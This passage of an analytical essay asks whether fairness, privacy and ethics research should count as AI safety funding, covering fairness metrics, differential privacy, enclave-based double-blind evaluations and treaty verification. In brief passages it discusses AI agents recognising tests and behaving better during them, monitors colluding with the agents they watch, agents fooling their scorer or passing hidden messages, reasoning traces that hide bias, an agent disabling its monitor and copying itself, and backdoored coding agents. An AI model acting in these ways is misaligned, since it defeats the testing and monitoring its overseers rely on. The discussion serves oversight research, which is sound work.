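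Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025 and note that most such risk management is still voluntary. Experts disagree about what safety cases add. According to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, supporters think that writing one forces researchers to examine their assumptions. Skeptics worry that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will reason toward that conclusion, and that the least responsible companies won't change their behavior.

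### What changes with general-purpose agents

Engineers can list the roads and weather conditions in which a self-driving car will operate, but nobody can write a comparable list for an agent that answers email, writes software and browses the internet. Even a domain that looks closed may not be. For example, OpenAI's supposedly isolated test agents found a way to exchange messages.

Developers can make an AI agent's worst mistakes more predictable by limiting what it can do, for example by allowing a shop's agent only to approve refunds of up to $50. This holds whatever model the agent uses. Traditional engineering should carry over well to such limits, since it doesn't depend on understanding the model completely. Many of NSF's first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants dealt with robots and vehicles, and their work on enforcing limits may be more useful for advanced AI than their work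 on controlling a particular machine.

Hazard analysis works best when engineers know how similar products have failed. Feakins and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on which events a log of failures should include for frontier models. *Safety Cases* concentrates on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But a badly specified goal can be dangerous long before it does that much harm, so a log of only catastrophes would leave out useful warnings.

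Unknown failure modes also make calculations about backup systems less reliable. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in one of every 1,000 tasks, and a monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in a million tasks. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, it may make the same mistakes or cooperate with the agent, and the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. A useful research project would measure how often the agent and monitor fail together.

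The most serious difference is that an AI agent may notice a test and behave better during it. Cars have done this only when people designed them to, as when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them. European regulators now measure emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. Developers of advanced AI can likewise make their tests look more like real work, but the system may be good at telling the difference.

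An AI agent's ability to recognize tests can greatly weaken the evidence from testing. Suppose an agent completes five million test tasks without a disaster, which would normally support a disaster rate below 0.6 per million tasks. If it recognized four million of them as tests, only the other million show how it behaves when it believes the consequences are real, so the results support only a rate below 3 per million. Even that limit may be too low, because the tasks it failed to recognize could be mostly simple ones that gave it little opportunity to do harm.

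## Does algorithmic fairness research reduce risks from advanced AI?

Fairness research aims to prevent discrimination, while robustness research and safety engineering aim to prevent dangerous failures. If fairness research reduces risks from advanced AI, it does so because its methods also work on other problems or because it makes AI easier to regulate.

### What fairness grants pay for

NSF and Amazon made 34 awards over the three rounds of their Fairness in AI program. One of the 13 awards from 2022 gave Bowling Green State University $392,993 to study the scores that juvenile justice systems use to estimate whether a young person will reoffend. These scores can influence whether a young person goes to a community program or a correctional center. The researchers planned to generate explanations of the scores, test whether young people and officials understood the explanations, and check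 whether the scores worked equally well for boys and girls.

A $500,000 project at the University of Illinois aimed to test and train speech recognition for people with regional accents, second-language accents or severe disabilities. A Harvard team received $560,345 to define fairness in terms of people's own preferences, using a system that informs refugee resettlement. The team started from the premise that common definitions of fairness can leave the groups they should protect worse off.

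These amounts probably understate what the projects cost. The call for proposals set a minimum of $600,000 per project, and NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says the agency's award listings leave out Amazon's contribution, so they show only the public share of the spending.

### Two definitions of fairness

Suppose a bank's system makes a yes-or-no decision *Ŷ* about each loan applicant, where 1 means approval. *Y* is 1 if the applicant would really repay, and *A* is the group the applicant belongs to. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group:

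Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes this as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" that American regulators apply to hiring. Under that rule, an employer who hires 50% of male applicants should hire at least 40% of female applicants.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, discuss two flaws in demographic parity. A bank could choose reliable borrowers in one group and unreliable ones in the other, and still comply as long as the percentages matched. And if the groups repay at different rates, a bank that knew exactly who would repay could not comply without turning down good borrowers or accepting bad ones. They proposed equalized odds instead:

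Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

This means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do people who would default. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, and the standard gets easier to meet as a system becomes more accurate. (Gains in fairness can therefore be hard to separate from gains in general ability.)

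### Why a fair score can't be fair in every way

People expect a risk tool's score to mean the same thing for everyone. A score is calibrated if people who receive it have the same probability of the outcome, whatever their group. The table shows a made-up, perfectly calibrated tool that rates defendants as high-risk or low-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Defendants who reoffend | 50 | 35 |
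| Rated high-risk | 50, of whom 40 reoffend (80%) | 25, of whom 20 reoffend (80%) |
| Rated low-risk | 50, of whom 10 reoffend (20%) | 75, of whom 15 reoffend (20%) |
| False positive rate (non-reoffenders rated high-risk) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| False negative rate (reoffenders rated low-risk) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |

A person in group A who would never reoffend is two and a half times as likely to get a high-risk rating as a similar person in group B. If someone adjusted the ratings in group B until both error rates were 20%, as in group A, the tool would rate 41 people in group B as high-risk. Of those, 28 (68%) would reoffend, compared with 80% of the people rated high-risk in group A. A judge would then have a reason to read the same rating differently depending on the defendant's group.

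No cleverer adjustment can avoid this. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these quantities:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, *p* is the share of the group that reoffends (its base rate), and PPV is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the high-risk rating is never wrong. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a more general version for scores with any number of levels. A score can be calibrated and have balanced errors only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even coming close to both requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base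 rates. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to algorithms.

The result explained a public dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating (45% against 23%). Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were calibrated. Both claims were true, and since 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, a calibrated tool had to make unequal errors.

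### Measures and values

Researchers on advanced AI worry about systems that do well on a measure but badly on what it was meant to capture. Fairness researchers have studied this problem closely. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the false positive rate is a poor guide to a group's well-being. In the example above, suppose police also arrest 50 harmless people from group A, and the tool correctly rates them all as low-risk. The group's false positive rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the tool treats nobody better than before, and 50 more people have been arrested.

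In fairness research, the problem is usually that people picked a poor measure. The worry about advanced AI is that a system will look for ways to exploit its measure, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to fool their scorer. Knowing that a statistic can mislead does little to stop this, so fairness research offers unusually clear examples of misleading measures but few defenses against a capable agent.

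Fairness researchers also have to consider whose values a system should serve. The theorem shows that somebody must choose between kinds of error that hurt different people, and mathematics can't settle that choice. NSF told applicants that choosing a fairness measure needs input from policy makers, business leaders and the justice system, among others. Developers of frontier models face similar choices whenever their users disagree about what is right. This question is relevant to the danger that a small group will use advanced AI to dominate everyone else. It is less relevant to loss of control, where the more urgent problem is getting a model to follow anyone's values at all.

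*Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) appeared in the proceedings of the Stanford Existential Risks Conference. Its inclusion shows some interest in a possible link between fairness and catastrophic risk, but it's not evidence that fairness methods reduce that risk.

### Do the methods work on frontier models?

Definitions of fairness transfer badly to general-purpose models. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that researchers designed these definitions for systems with structured data and a specific use. A general-purpose model serves so many populations and purposes, each with its own requirements, that nobody can make it fair for all of them at once. Removing sensitive information from the training data isn't feasible, because ordinary text is full of clues about people's gender, origin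 and class. Combining fair components also doesn't guarantee a fair system. Anthis and colleagues still see useful work in testing models for particular uses, setting standards for developers, and using AI to help evaluate models in many more situations.

Auditing methods have transferred better. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, adapted a long-established test for hiring discrimination, which uses résumés that are identical apart from signs of race or gender. They tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using several different warnings not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in simple tests. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by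 up to 12%. The differences consistently favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

In a hiring audit, the models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications and never revealed the bias. This is probably the most useful finding here for people who oversee advanced AI, because they also read models' reasoning for signs of trouble. The audit showed that this monitoring can miss a consistent influence on a model's decisions. It doesn't show that the models were deliberately hiding anything or that they had recognized the simple tests as tests.

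Audits that look only at decisions have a limit that Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016. Different causes, some of which seem fair and others not, can produce exactly the same statistics about groups, decisions and outcomes. Karvonen and Marks went inside the models instead. They compared average activations for the two groups to find a direction *u* that represents race or gender, and then moved every activation *v* to the midpoint *b* along that direction:

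v′ = v + (b − v·u)u

If activations along the race direction average 3 for white candidates and −1 for Black candidates, the edit sets every candidate's activation along that direction to 1. In open models, this reduced the bias to below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%. Most of the models lost little general ability, although one family lost up to 3.7% on a standard knowledge test.

The technique comes partly from fairness research, where researchers had earlier tried to erase race or gender from a network's internal representations so thoroughly that a simple classifier could no longer detect it. Karvonen and Marks also drew on newer work on steering language models. Anthropic intervened in a similar way when it suppressed test-related representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 2022 awards, the closest to this work is a $331,698 project at Michigan State University on removing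 discriminatory information from the representations used in face recognition. Anyone who wanted to count that project as AI safety research would need to show that its results had influenced methods for frontier models.

Two studies from 2026 offer less evidence on this question than their subjects suggest. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of sixteen models with about 1.9 billion data points, which shows that bias audits can be very large. It also warns that auditors usually sacrifice realism for experimental control, the weakness Karvonen and Marks exposed in simpler tests. Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, found that traditional methods for reducing bias in tabular data, such as loan records, were both fairer and more accurate than methods based on language models. This gives a bank good reason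 to keep its existing methods, but it does not show whether those methods would make a language model safer.

### Does fairness research make AI easier to govern?

Critch's case for fairness research depends much less on the field's methods. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) starts from governance demands, his term for social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid some large-scale effect. Two examples are "AI should be fair" and "AI should not cause human extinction."

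Legislators and professional bodies rarely require something that looks technically impossible. Companies can plausibly call a demand unreasonable if the necessary methods are ten years away, but this is harder once researchers have published the methods, and harder still once one company has used them. Technical work can therefore make it possible for laws to require what the public wants. Critch wants researchers to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start on solutions early, without exaggerating how complete those solutions are. He considers this the most important thing computer scientists can do to prevent extinction.

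Critch argued that fairness research responds to an existing demand and thereby "legitimizes the cause of AI governance itself". He also hoped it would get researchers to think about society as a whole and work against concentrated power, since it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. He gave fairness 6 out of 10 for usefulness against extinction risk, compared with 1 out of 10 for robustness, but acknowledged that most fairness research had not been done with that risk in mind.

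Better ways to measure bias plausibly make it easier to pass rules against biased AI. It is much less clear whether they make it easier to pass rules about loss of control, because a company could accept that bias is measurable and still insist that nobody knows how to test an agent for hidden objectives.

Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, liked Critch's general principle but drew a different conclusion. Medical device makers, including those that make AI diagnostic equipment, have to document each step of development and quality control. Regulators audit the records and can keep a product off the market if the process isn't good enough. Holtman argued that governments could impose the same requirements on developers of powerful AI without any technical innovation, so campaigners don't have to wait for progress in fairness, interpretability or accountability research.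 He therefore ranked all three lower and gave more weight to problems that have no low-tech solution, such as designing systems that accept correction. The thread contains no reply from Critch.

Holtman is right that governments can require records and inspections now. But inspectors also have to judge whether the recorded evidence is reliable, and test results can be poor evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Critch's argument is stronger for requirements that depend on this judgment, because a law can't sensibly require proof that nobody knows how to produce. This supports research on interpretability and testing much more than research on fair lending.

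### What other researchers said

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human preferences, wrote several comments on Critch's post, none of them about fairness itself. He defended research on robustness and alignment, which Critch had scored low, and argued that giving developers better control over what their systems try to do directly reduces the risk of AI doing things nobody wants. In discussing computational social choice, the study of algorithms for group decisions, he agreed that institutions need to improve, but expected most of that work not to look like AI research and doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. The same doubt could also apply to fairness research, although he didn't say so.

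Critch replied that making each AI system more obedient to its own user could speed up conflict between users. He thinks AI systems also have to fit into society by being transparent and visibly fair, because disputes about what they do would otherwise create political instability and competitive pressure. This disagreement is about where the danger comes from. Fairness research has little to offer if the danger comes mainly from single systems that escape control, but it is more relevant if the danger comes mainly from many institutions competing through AI. In that case, the research would have to address fairness between companies, countries and the public, which few of the grants study.

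Another commenter, Daniel Filan, objected that Critch seemed to favor public demands in general, although many are unjust or useless. For example, established companies can shape regulations to keep competitors out. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands, but argued that fairness is one of them because people fight less when things are fairer. He didn't mind that researchers hadn't settled on the best definition of fairness, because he cared more that technical people were thinking about it at all. That makes his argument hard to test, since almost any fairness grant would get technical people thinking about fairness.

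Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, suggested a more practical way to meet such demands. He expected most of them to be for AI with some loosely defined property, such as fairness or honesty. Developers could identify which behaviors have the property, train the system to produce them, and use robustness research to make sure it keeps doing so in new situations. If Shah is right, general methods for training and robustness would achieve much of what Critch expects from research on particular demands.

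### A fair system can still escape control

The equations for demographic parity and equalized odds only have variables for a person's group, the decision and the outcome. An AI agent that approves loans could therefore disable its monitor and copy itself to another company's servers without violating either criterion, as long as its approval and error rates stayed equal across groups.

The grants also have little to do with such agents. None of the 13 project titles that NSF listed in 2022 mentions a general-purpose model or an autonomous agent. Most of Amazon's descriptions concern a particular kind of decision or service, such as graduate admissions, translation or advertising auctions. The previous round, which NSF (2021) announced, was similar, with projects on hiring, courts and medicine, though one project organized members of the public to look for bias in AI systems. Timing partly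 explains this, because applicants for the 2022 awards had to submit proposals by August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. But a count of research on advanced AI should reflect what the projects studied. Including the 2022 round would add as much as $9.5 million to the count without adding a project directly about advanced AI.

A new fairness grant could have a better claim to count as AI safety research. Karvonen and Marks report that LinkedIn and Indeed already use language models on platforms that handle hundreds of millions of candidate profiles. If many employers relied on the same few models, a bias in one of them could affect the same person's applications to many jobs, and the harm could be widespread enough to count as social disruption from advanced AI. A project that measured such bias in frontier models would belong in the total even if it had nothing to do with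 loss of control.

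## Does privacy-preserving machine learning bear on catastrophic risk?

Privacy research protects the data used to make decisions about people, whereas fairness research aims to prevent those decisions from being unjust. The main privacy techniques are differential privacy, federated learning, and computation on encrypted data or inside secure hardware.

### Hiding one person in a count

Even a simple statistic can reveal someone's private information. If a clinic announces that 37 of its patients have HIV, a person who knows the status of every patient but one, and has counted 36 cases, learns that the last patient has it too.

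Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the result can depend on any one person. One patient changes the clinic's count by at most 1, so it is enough to add a random number z drawn with probability density (ε/2)·e^(−ε|z|).

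With ε = 0.5, the clinic might publish 40. The probability density of that result is 0.056 if the true count is 37 and 0.034 if it is 36. The ratio is e^0.5, or about 1.65, which is the most the definition allows. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the last patient had HIV can now be at most 62% sure.

| ε | Average error in the count | Highest certainty after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
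| 0.1 | 10 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 99% |

ε adds up over separate releases, so ten counts at 0.5 give patients only as much protection as one count at 5. Developers train a model with differential privacy by limiting how far each example can move the model's parameters and adding noise at every step. This usually makes the model less accurate.

### Keeping data where it is

In federated learning, several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each one trains on its own records and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a server, which averages them in proportion to the number of records. If a hospital with 300 records would raise a parameter by 0.2 and one with 100 records would raise it by 0.6, the server raises it by

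(300 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.3

The changes can still reveal something about the records, so developers often add differential privacy.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the key's owner can read, but it is very slow for large models. Secure hardware is much faster. A chip with a secure enclave encrypts whatever a program keeps in memory, so even the company running the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software inside the enclave, and outsiders can check this signature, called an attestation, before they send any data.

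None of this changes a trained model's capabilities or goals. An agent trained on encrypted data could break into a website as competently as one trained on unencrypted data. This is a good reason to leave most privacy research out of a total for AI safety research, as ETO does. The choice matters because privacy's share of NSF's AI funding had grown so much by 2022. But the same techniques can protect a company's model or an evaluator's test questions, which gives them a more plausible connection to catastrophic risk.

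### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Outside evaluators usually send their questions through a company's ordinary interface, so the company can read them, and they may end up in the training data for its next model. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model themselves, but companies rarely hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no company that has given an outside evaluator the unencrypted weights of a frontier model to keep a benchmark secret.

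They tried a different arrangement in 2026 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The company and the evaluator both check an enclave's attestation, then send the enclave their encrypted material. Each side also has to approve the other's code. That code may contain trade secrets, so the design lets each side black out parts of its own if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The enclave runs the test once both sides agree.

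AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, tested a Google model with unreleased questions from AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark. No model had processed these questions before, and they covered subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. The evaluators never saw the model's weights and Google never saw the questions or answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software. AVERI graded the results of its own test and gave Google a confidential report, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned that the method can work, but not how safe the model is.

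The protection was also weaker than the design is meant to provide. Google's model relied on some proprietary code that the partners could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. Outsiders can't rebuild the exact operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Google's own services, running on its own cloud, signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it, but an evaluator who seriously distrusted Google would have had good reason to refuse.

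Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort than computing. They put the slowdown from encryption at under 5%, a figure that comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA and not from the pilot. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK's AI institute that used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public data. Computing was also a small part of that rehearsal, taking only 71 seconds of the 28 minutes everyone spent on a call.

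Getting from the rehearsal to the pilot took substantial funding. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a two-year, $10.9 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which categorized the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. So at least one funder concerned with catastrophic risk treats this kind of privacy engineering as safety work.

The method is most useful when the test questions are dangerous or secret. A government that wants to know whether a model can help design a weapon may not be able to show a company its questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, also expect the method to matter most for sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or those run by government bodies.

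An enclave can hide test questions from Google, but Gemini still has to read them and could recognize that it is being tested. Outside researchers would have a better chance of noticing this recognition if they could examine the model's activations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) reports that most external assessments use only inputs and outputs. An enclave could in principle run an evaluator's probes on a proprietary model without releasing its weights. The 2026 pilot only graded answers, so this more valuable use has yet to be demonstrated.

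The case for using enclaves to make rules enforceable is stronger than it was a few years ago. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits, according to MINT Research. The law doesn't depend on enclaves, but they could give auditors access that companies would otherwise refuse. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluation methods that could inform voluntary standards.

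A system that uses secure hardware can still leak. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and waited for someone to use them. A reseller then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs models only in secure hardware. Secrets can also escape before they reach the hardware, so this doesn't prove that anyone broke it, and an evaluator would need to check the whole path that its questions take.

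### Verifying a treaty without exposing secrets

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would face the same problem with higher stakes. Each would want evidence that the others were complying but would not want to show a rival its code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that data centers keep a record of what their chips do. A data center that all sides trust could then repeat parts of the declared work and report only whether the results match.

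Repeating a small part can be enough. Imagine that a country divides the record of a training run into 10,000 pieces and falsifies 2% of them. Inspectors who repeat 150 pieces chosen at random will find at least one false piece with a probability of about

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

This takes only 1.5% of the computing power of the original run. But if the country can hide a violation by falsifying only two pieces, it will escape detection about 97% of the time.

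The inspectors' data center also needs access to the code. The proposal acknowledges that governments might consider this information as sensitive as the location of their nuclear weapons. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building the check into the chips used for training. These chips could certify that a training run met agreed requirements, such as those on a model's size or evaluation results, without revealing the exact figures.

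These are designs, and the closest working demonstration covers tests of a finished model, not training. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, inside an enclave. The enclave signs a record that ties the score to fingerprints of the exact model, test code and questions. Under their protocol, users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested. A treaty that required safety tests before deployment would need something similar, because a country could otherwise test one model and deploy another.

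Their prototype was slow and expensive because the enclave worked only with ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The enclave caused little of the slowdown, since the same number of processor cores produced only 2.04 tokens per second without it. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 58.9% to 51.4%. They expect enclaves on graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about five times.

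Trust is harder to fix than speed. Every enclave depends on secret keys that the manufacturer builds into the chip, so either China would have to trust an American company's keys or the United States would have to trust a Chinese company's. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers and letting each party choose which attestation to believe. That makes results harder to fake but secrets easier to steal, because an attacker needs to break only one of the chips.

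An enclave also cannot reveal a data center that a country has not declared. Inspectors would need other methods to find one, such as satellite images or records of chip sales. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed confidential computing, repeated computation and physical sensors. Privacy research could supply one part of a verification system, but nobody has yet tested such a system between rival states.

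### From leaked phone numbers to weapons knowledge

Privacy researchers also study what models memorize. In 2021, a team that included researchers from Google and OpenAI showed that anyone could extract hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, including names and phone numbers. Some passages appeared in only one training document. Such leaks, and laws that let people demand the deletion of their data, led researchers to look for ways to remove the influence of specific records from a trained model. The usual standard is that the model should behave as if it had never been trained on those records.

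People worried about catastrophe want to remove knowledge of how to make weapons from models. In 2024, researchers led by the Center for AI Safety altered a model's activations until it did only slightly better than guessing on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Later that year, a team led from ETH Zurich recovered most of the ability by retraining a model altered this way on ten unrelated examples. The first method had hidden the knowledge without removing it, and testing against the privacy standard would have revealed this failure.

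In 2025, EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and others got a better result by filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an agent with a search engine might get around the protection.

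This work draws more on careful data selection than on privacy techniques. Differential privacy would be a poor substitute. It limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. That limit is a factor of e^ε for one record, but it weakens to e^(kε) for a fact that appears in *k* records. With ε = 0.1 and 100 documents, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, which is effectively no protection. Differential privacy is designed to preserve what many records have in common, and dangerous knowledge in textbooks and papers often appears in many records.

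A grant to stop models from reciting people's phone numbers shouldn't count as funding for research on advanced-AI risk just because the research is about memorization. There would be a good case for counting it if the researchers also tested whether their method removes hazardous knowledge and whether an attacker can restore it.

### Could privacy research speed up AI?

Hospitals, banks and governments hold large amounts of data that they can't or won't share with AI developers. If privacy techniques make them willing to share it, AI could become more capable, which may increase catastrophic risk. OpenMined describes its mission as creating "the public network for non-public information". The techniques can also lead people to use existing models where they would not otherwise have trusted them. Google's *Private AI Compute*, for example, lets Gemini models in the cloud process sensitive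 information that might otherwise stay on a person's phone.

How much this matters depends on the data. Medical scans would mainly improve medical AI. Detailed records of how people do office work are more worrying, since developers could use them to train agents that do whole jobs with little supervision. But frontier models have improved very quickly without general access to such records, and the noise that differential privacy adds tends to make models worse. The worry is a reason to look closely at grants for training on sensitive data, but it hardly applies to an enclave that lets an auditor test a finished model.

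### One call, two kinds of protection

The EU's SecureAI call combines privacy with research that has a much clearer connection to advanced-AI risk. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (2026) offered €21.2 million for projects on the security, privacy and robustness of AI, with applications due by 15 September 2026. Applicants had to contribute to at least one of four outcomes:

- models that resist hostile manipulation
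- defenses against new types of attack
- ways to detect and limit attacks such as poisoned training data and backdoors
- privacy techniques that keep data confidential when governments and companies run AI in-house

The first three could help protect advanced AI. For instance, an attacker who planted a backdoor in a widely used coding agent could make it insert security holes whenever a certain phrase appeared. The fourth mainly protects the customer's data. According to RVO's *Horizon Europe*, a notice from the Dutch enterprise agency, this part covers training as well as use, so it could also make more sensitive data available for AI development.

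The call doesn't divide its budget by outcome. RVO expects it to fund only four or five projects, and each could concentrate on a single outcome, so counting three-quarters of the money (€15.9 million) as a compromise might not match how it is spent.

Some projects can't be divided into privacy research and security research. The call includes robust federated learning, where privacy creates a security problem: the server never receives the participants' data, so it can't check whether the data has been poisoned. If two honest hospitals propose to change a parameter by 0.9 and 1.1, and an attacker proposes 100, the average is 34. A server that uses the median instead gets 1.1. Research on such defenses protects both the model and the patients' records, but it reduces the risk from advanced AI only if people train advanced AI this way or can use the defenses elsewhere.

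The eligibility rules make research on the internals of leading American companies' models less likely. NKCS's *Verbesserung der Sicherheit, Privatsphäre und Robustheit von KI-Modellen und -Systemen* (2025), a German summary of the call, says applicants must not be under the direct or indirect control of countries outside the program. European researchers can still study open-weight models, and a method for finding backdoors in them could also work on proprietary models.

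Anyone adding up funding for research on advanced-AI risk should therefore leave SecureAI out until the grants are public, then classify them one by one. A project that looks for backdoors in large language models should count in full, but one that keeps a ministry's documents confidential should do so only if it also helps outsiders examine advanced AI. There are so few projects that classifying one differently could change the total by €4 million or more.

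## Does research on ethics, law and society belong in a safety total?

Trustworthy-AI programs also pay lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to study the ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) of AI. Most of this research doesn't change AI systems themselves, so it can reduce risks from advanced AI only by changing what developers, governments or the public do. The best-documented attempt to fund ELSI research was in genetics, where the term originated.

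### What the genome project got for its 5%

In October 1988 James Watson, who was leading the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health, announced at a press conference that part of the budget would pay for studies of the project's effects on society. The worry was that employers and insurers would use genetic tests against people, and governments had already badly misused ideas about heredity through eugenics.

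According to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022), the share of the Human Genome Project's budget set aside for this research began at 3% and reached 5% in 1991, and Congress made 5% a legal minimum in 1993. The project ended in 2003, but the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) still sets money aside for the research. The amount was $23.53 million in fiscal 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

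Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with helping to produce the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. The research also contributed to the evidence behind the Supreme Court's decision against Myriad Genetics, which limited the patenting of genes. Other results include better consent forms and rules for sharing genomic data. It's hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway, and some of the people giving the credit are at a Stanford center that NHGRI funds.

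The philosopher Philip Kitcher complained that the program paid too much attention to social consequences and too little to steering the research itself, according to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*. His complaint is only partly fair, because consent forms and data-sharing rules did change how geneticists ran their studies. But Dolan and colleagues list no decision to stop or delay a line of genetic research among the achievements.

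Watson may never have wanted that kind of influence. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying of the program, "It kept us from being attacked". Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the program's advisory group, recalled him saying he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She was not a neutral witness, because she had resigned in 1996 after a dispute with Watson's successor, Francis Collins, who had vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioral genetics. The group was gone by 1997, and the panels that replaced it mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities.

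### Two British programs

The UK has two large programs for similar research on AI. One, Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), brings the arts and humanities into the field. Its planned budget is £15.9 million, according to *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors*, a notice from UKRI, the national research funder. The budget includes £3.5 million for three projects on live music, the arts and the environmental governance of AI. BRAID is due to run until May 2029, according to UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*. The program has also awarded 25 fellowships, commissioned seven artworks and funded seven British-American projects on the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI.

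Responsible AI UK has £31 million in funding. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* describes it as a four-year program, while King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* says it runs for five years. The program's main projects deal with health and social care, policing and finance. In November 2026 its website listed events into March 2027, so the program is still active.

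RAi UK's annual report (2025) counts 157 publications and 36 instances of influence on policy. It also describes some work on advanced AI. RAi UK researchers contributed to the International AI Safety Report, although the chief executive's role as a senior adviser focused on sustainability.

Counting both programs in full would add £46.9 million to a British total for AI safety research.

### Five kinds of research

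ELSI work varies so much that it would be a mistake to include all of it in the safety total or to exclude all of it. The examples below come from the British programs and from TRAILS, the American institute for trustworthy AI.

| Kind of research | Example | When it could reduce advanced-AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normative theory | BRAID's search for a "positive humane vision for AI" | Developers or lawmakers use it to decide whose instructions a powerful system should follow. |
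| Users' trust | A TRAILS study of how people express trust in AI | It helps people notice when a system doesn't deserve their trust. |
| Law and liability | A Responsible AI UK project on police use of uncertain predictions | It leads to rules that make developers prevent severe harm. |
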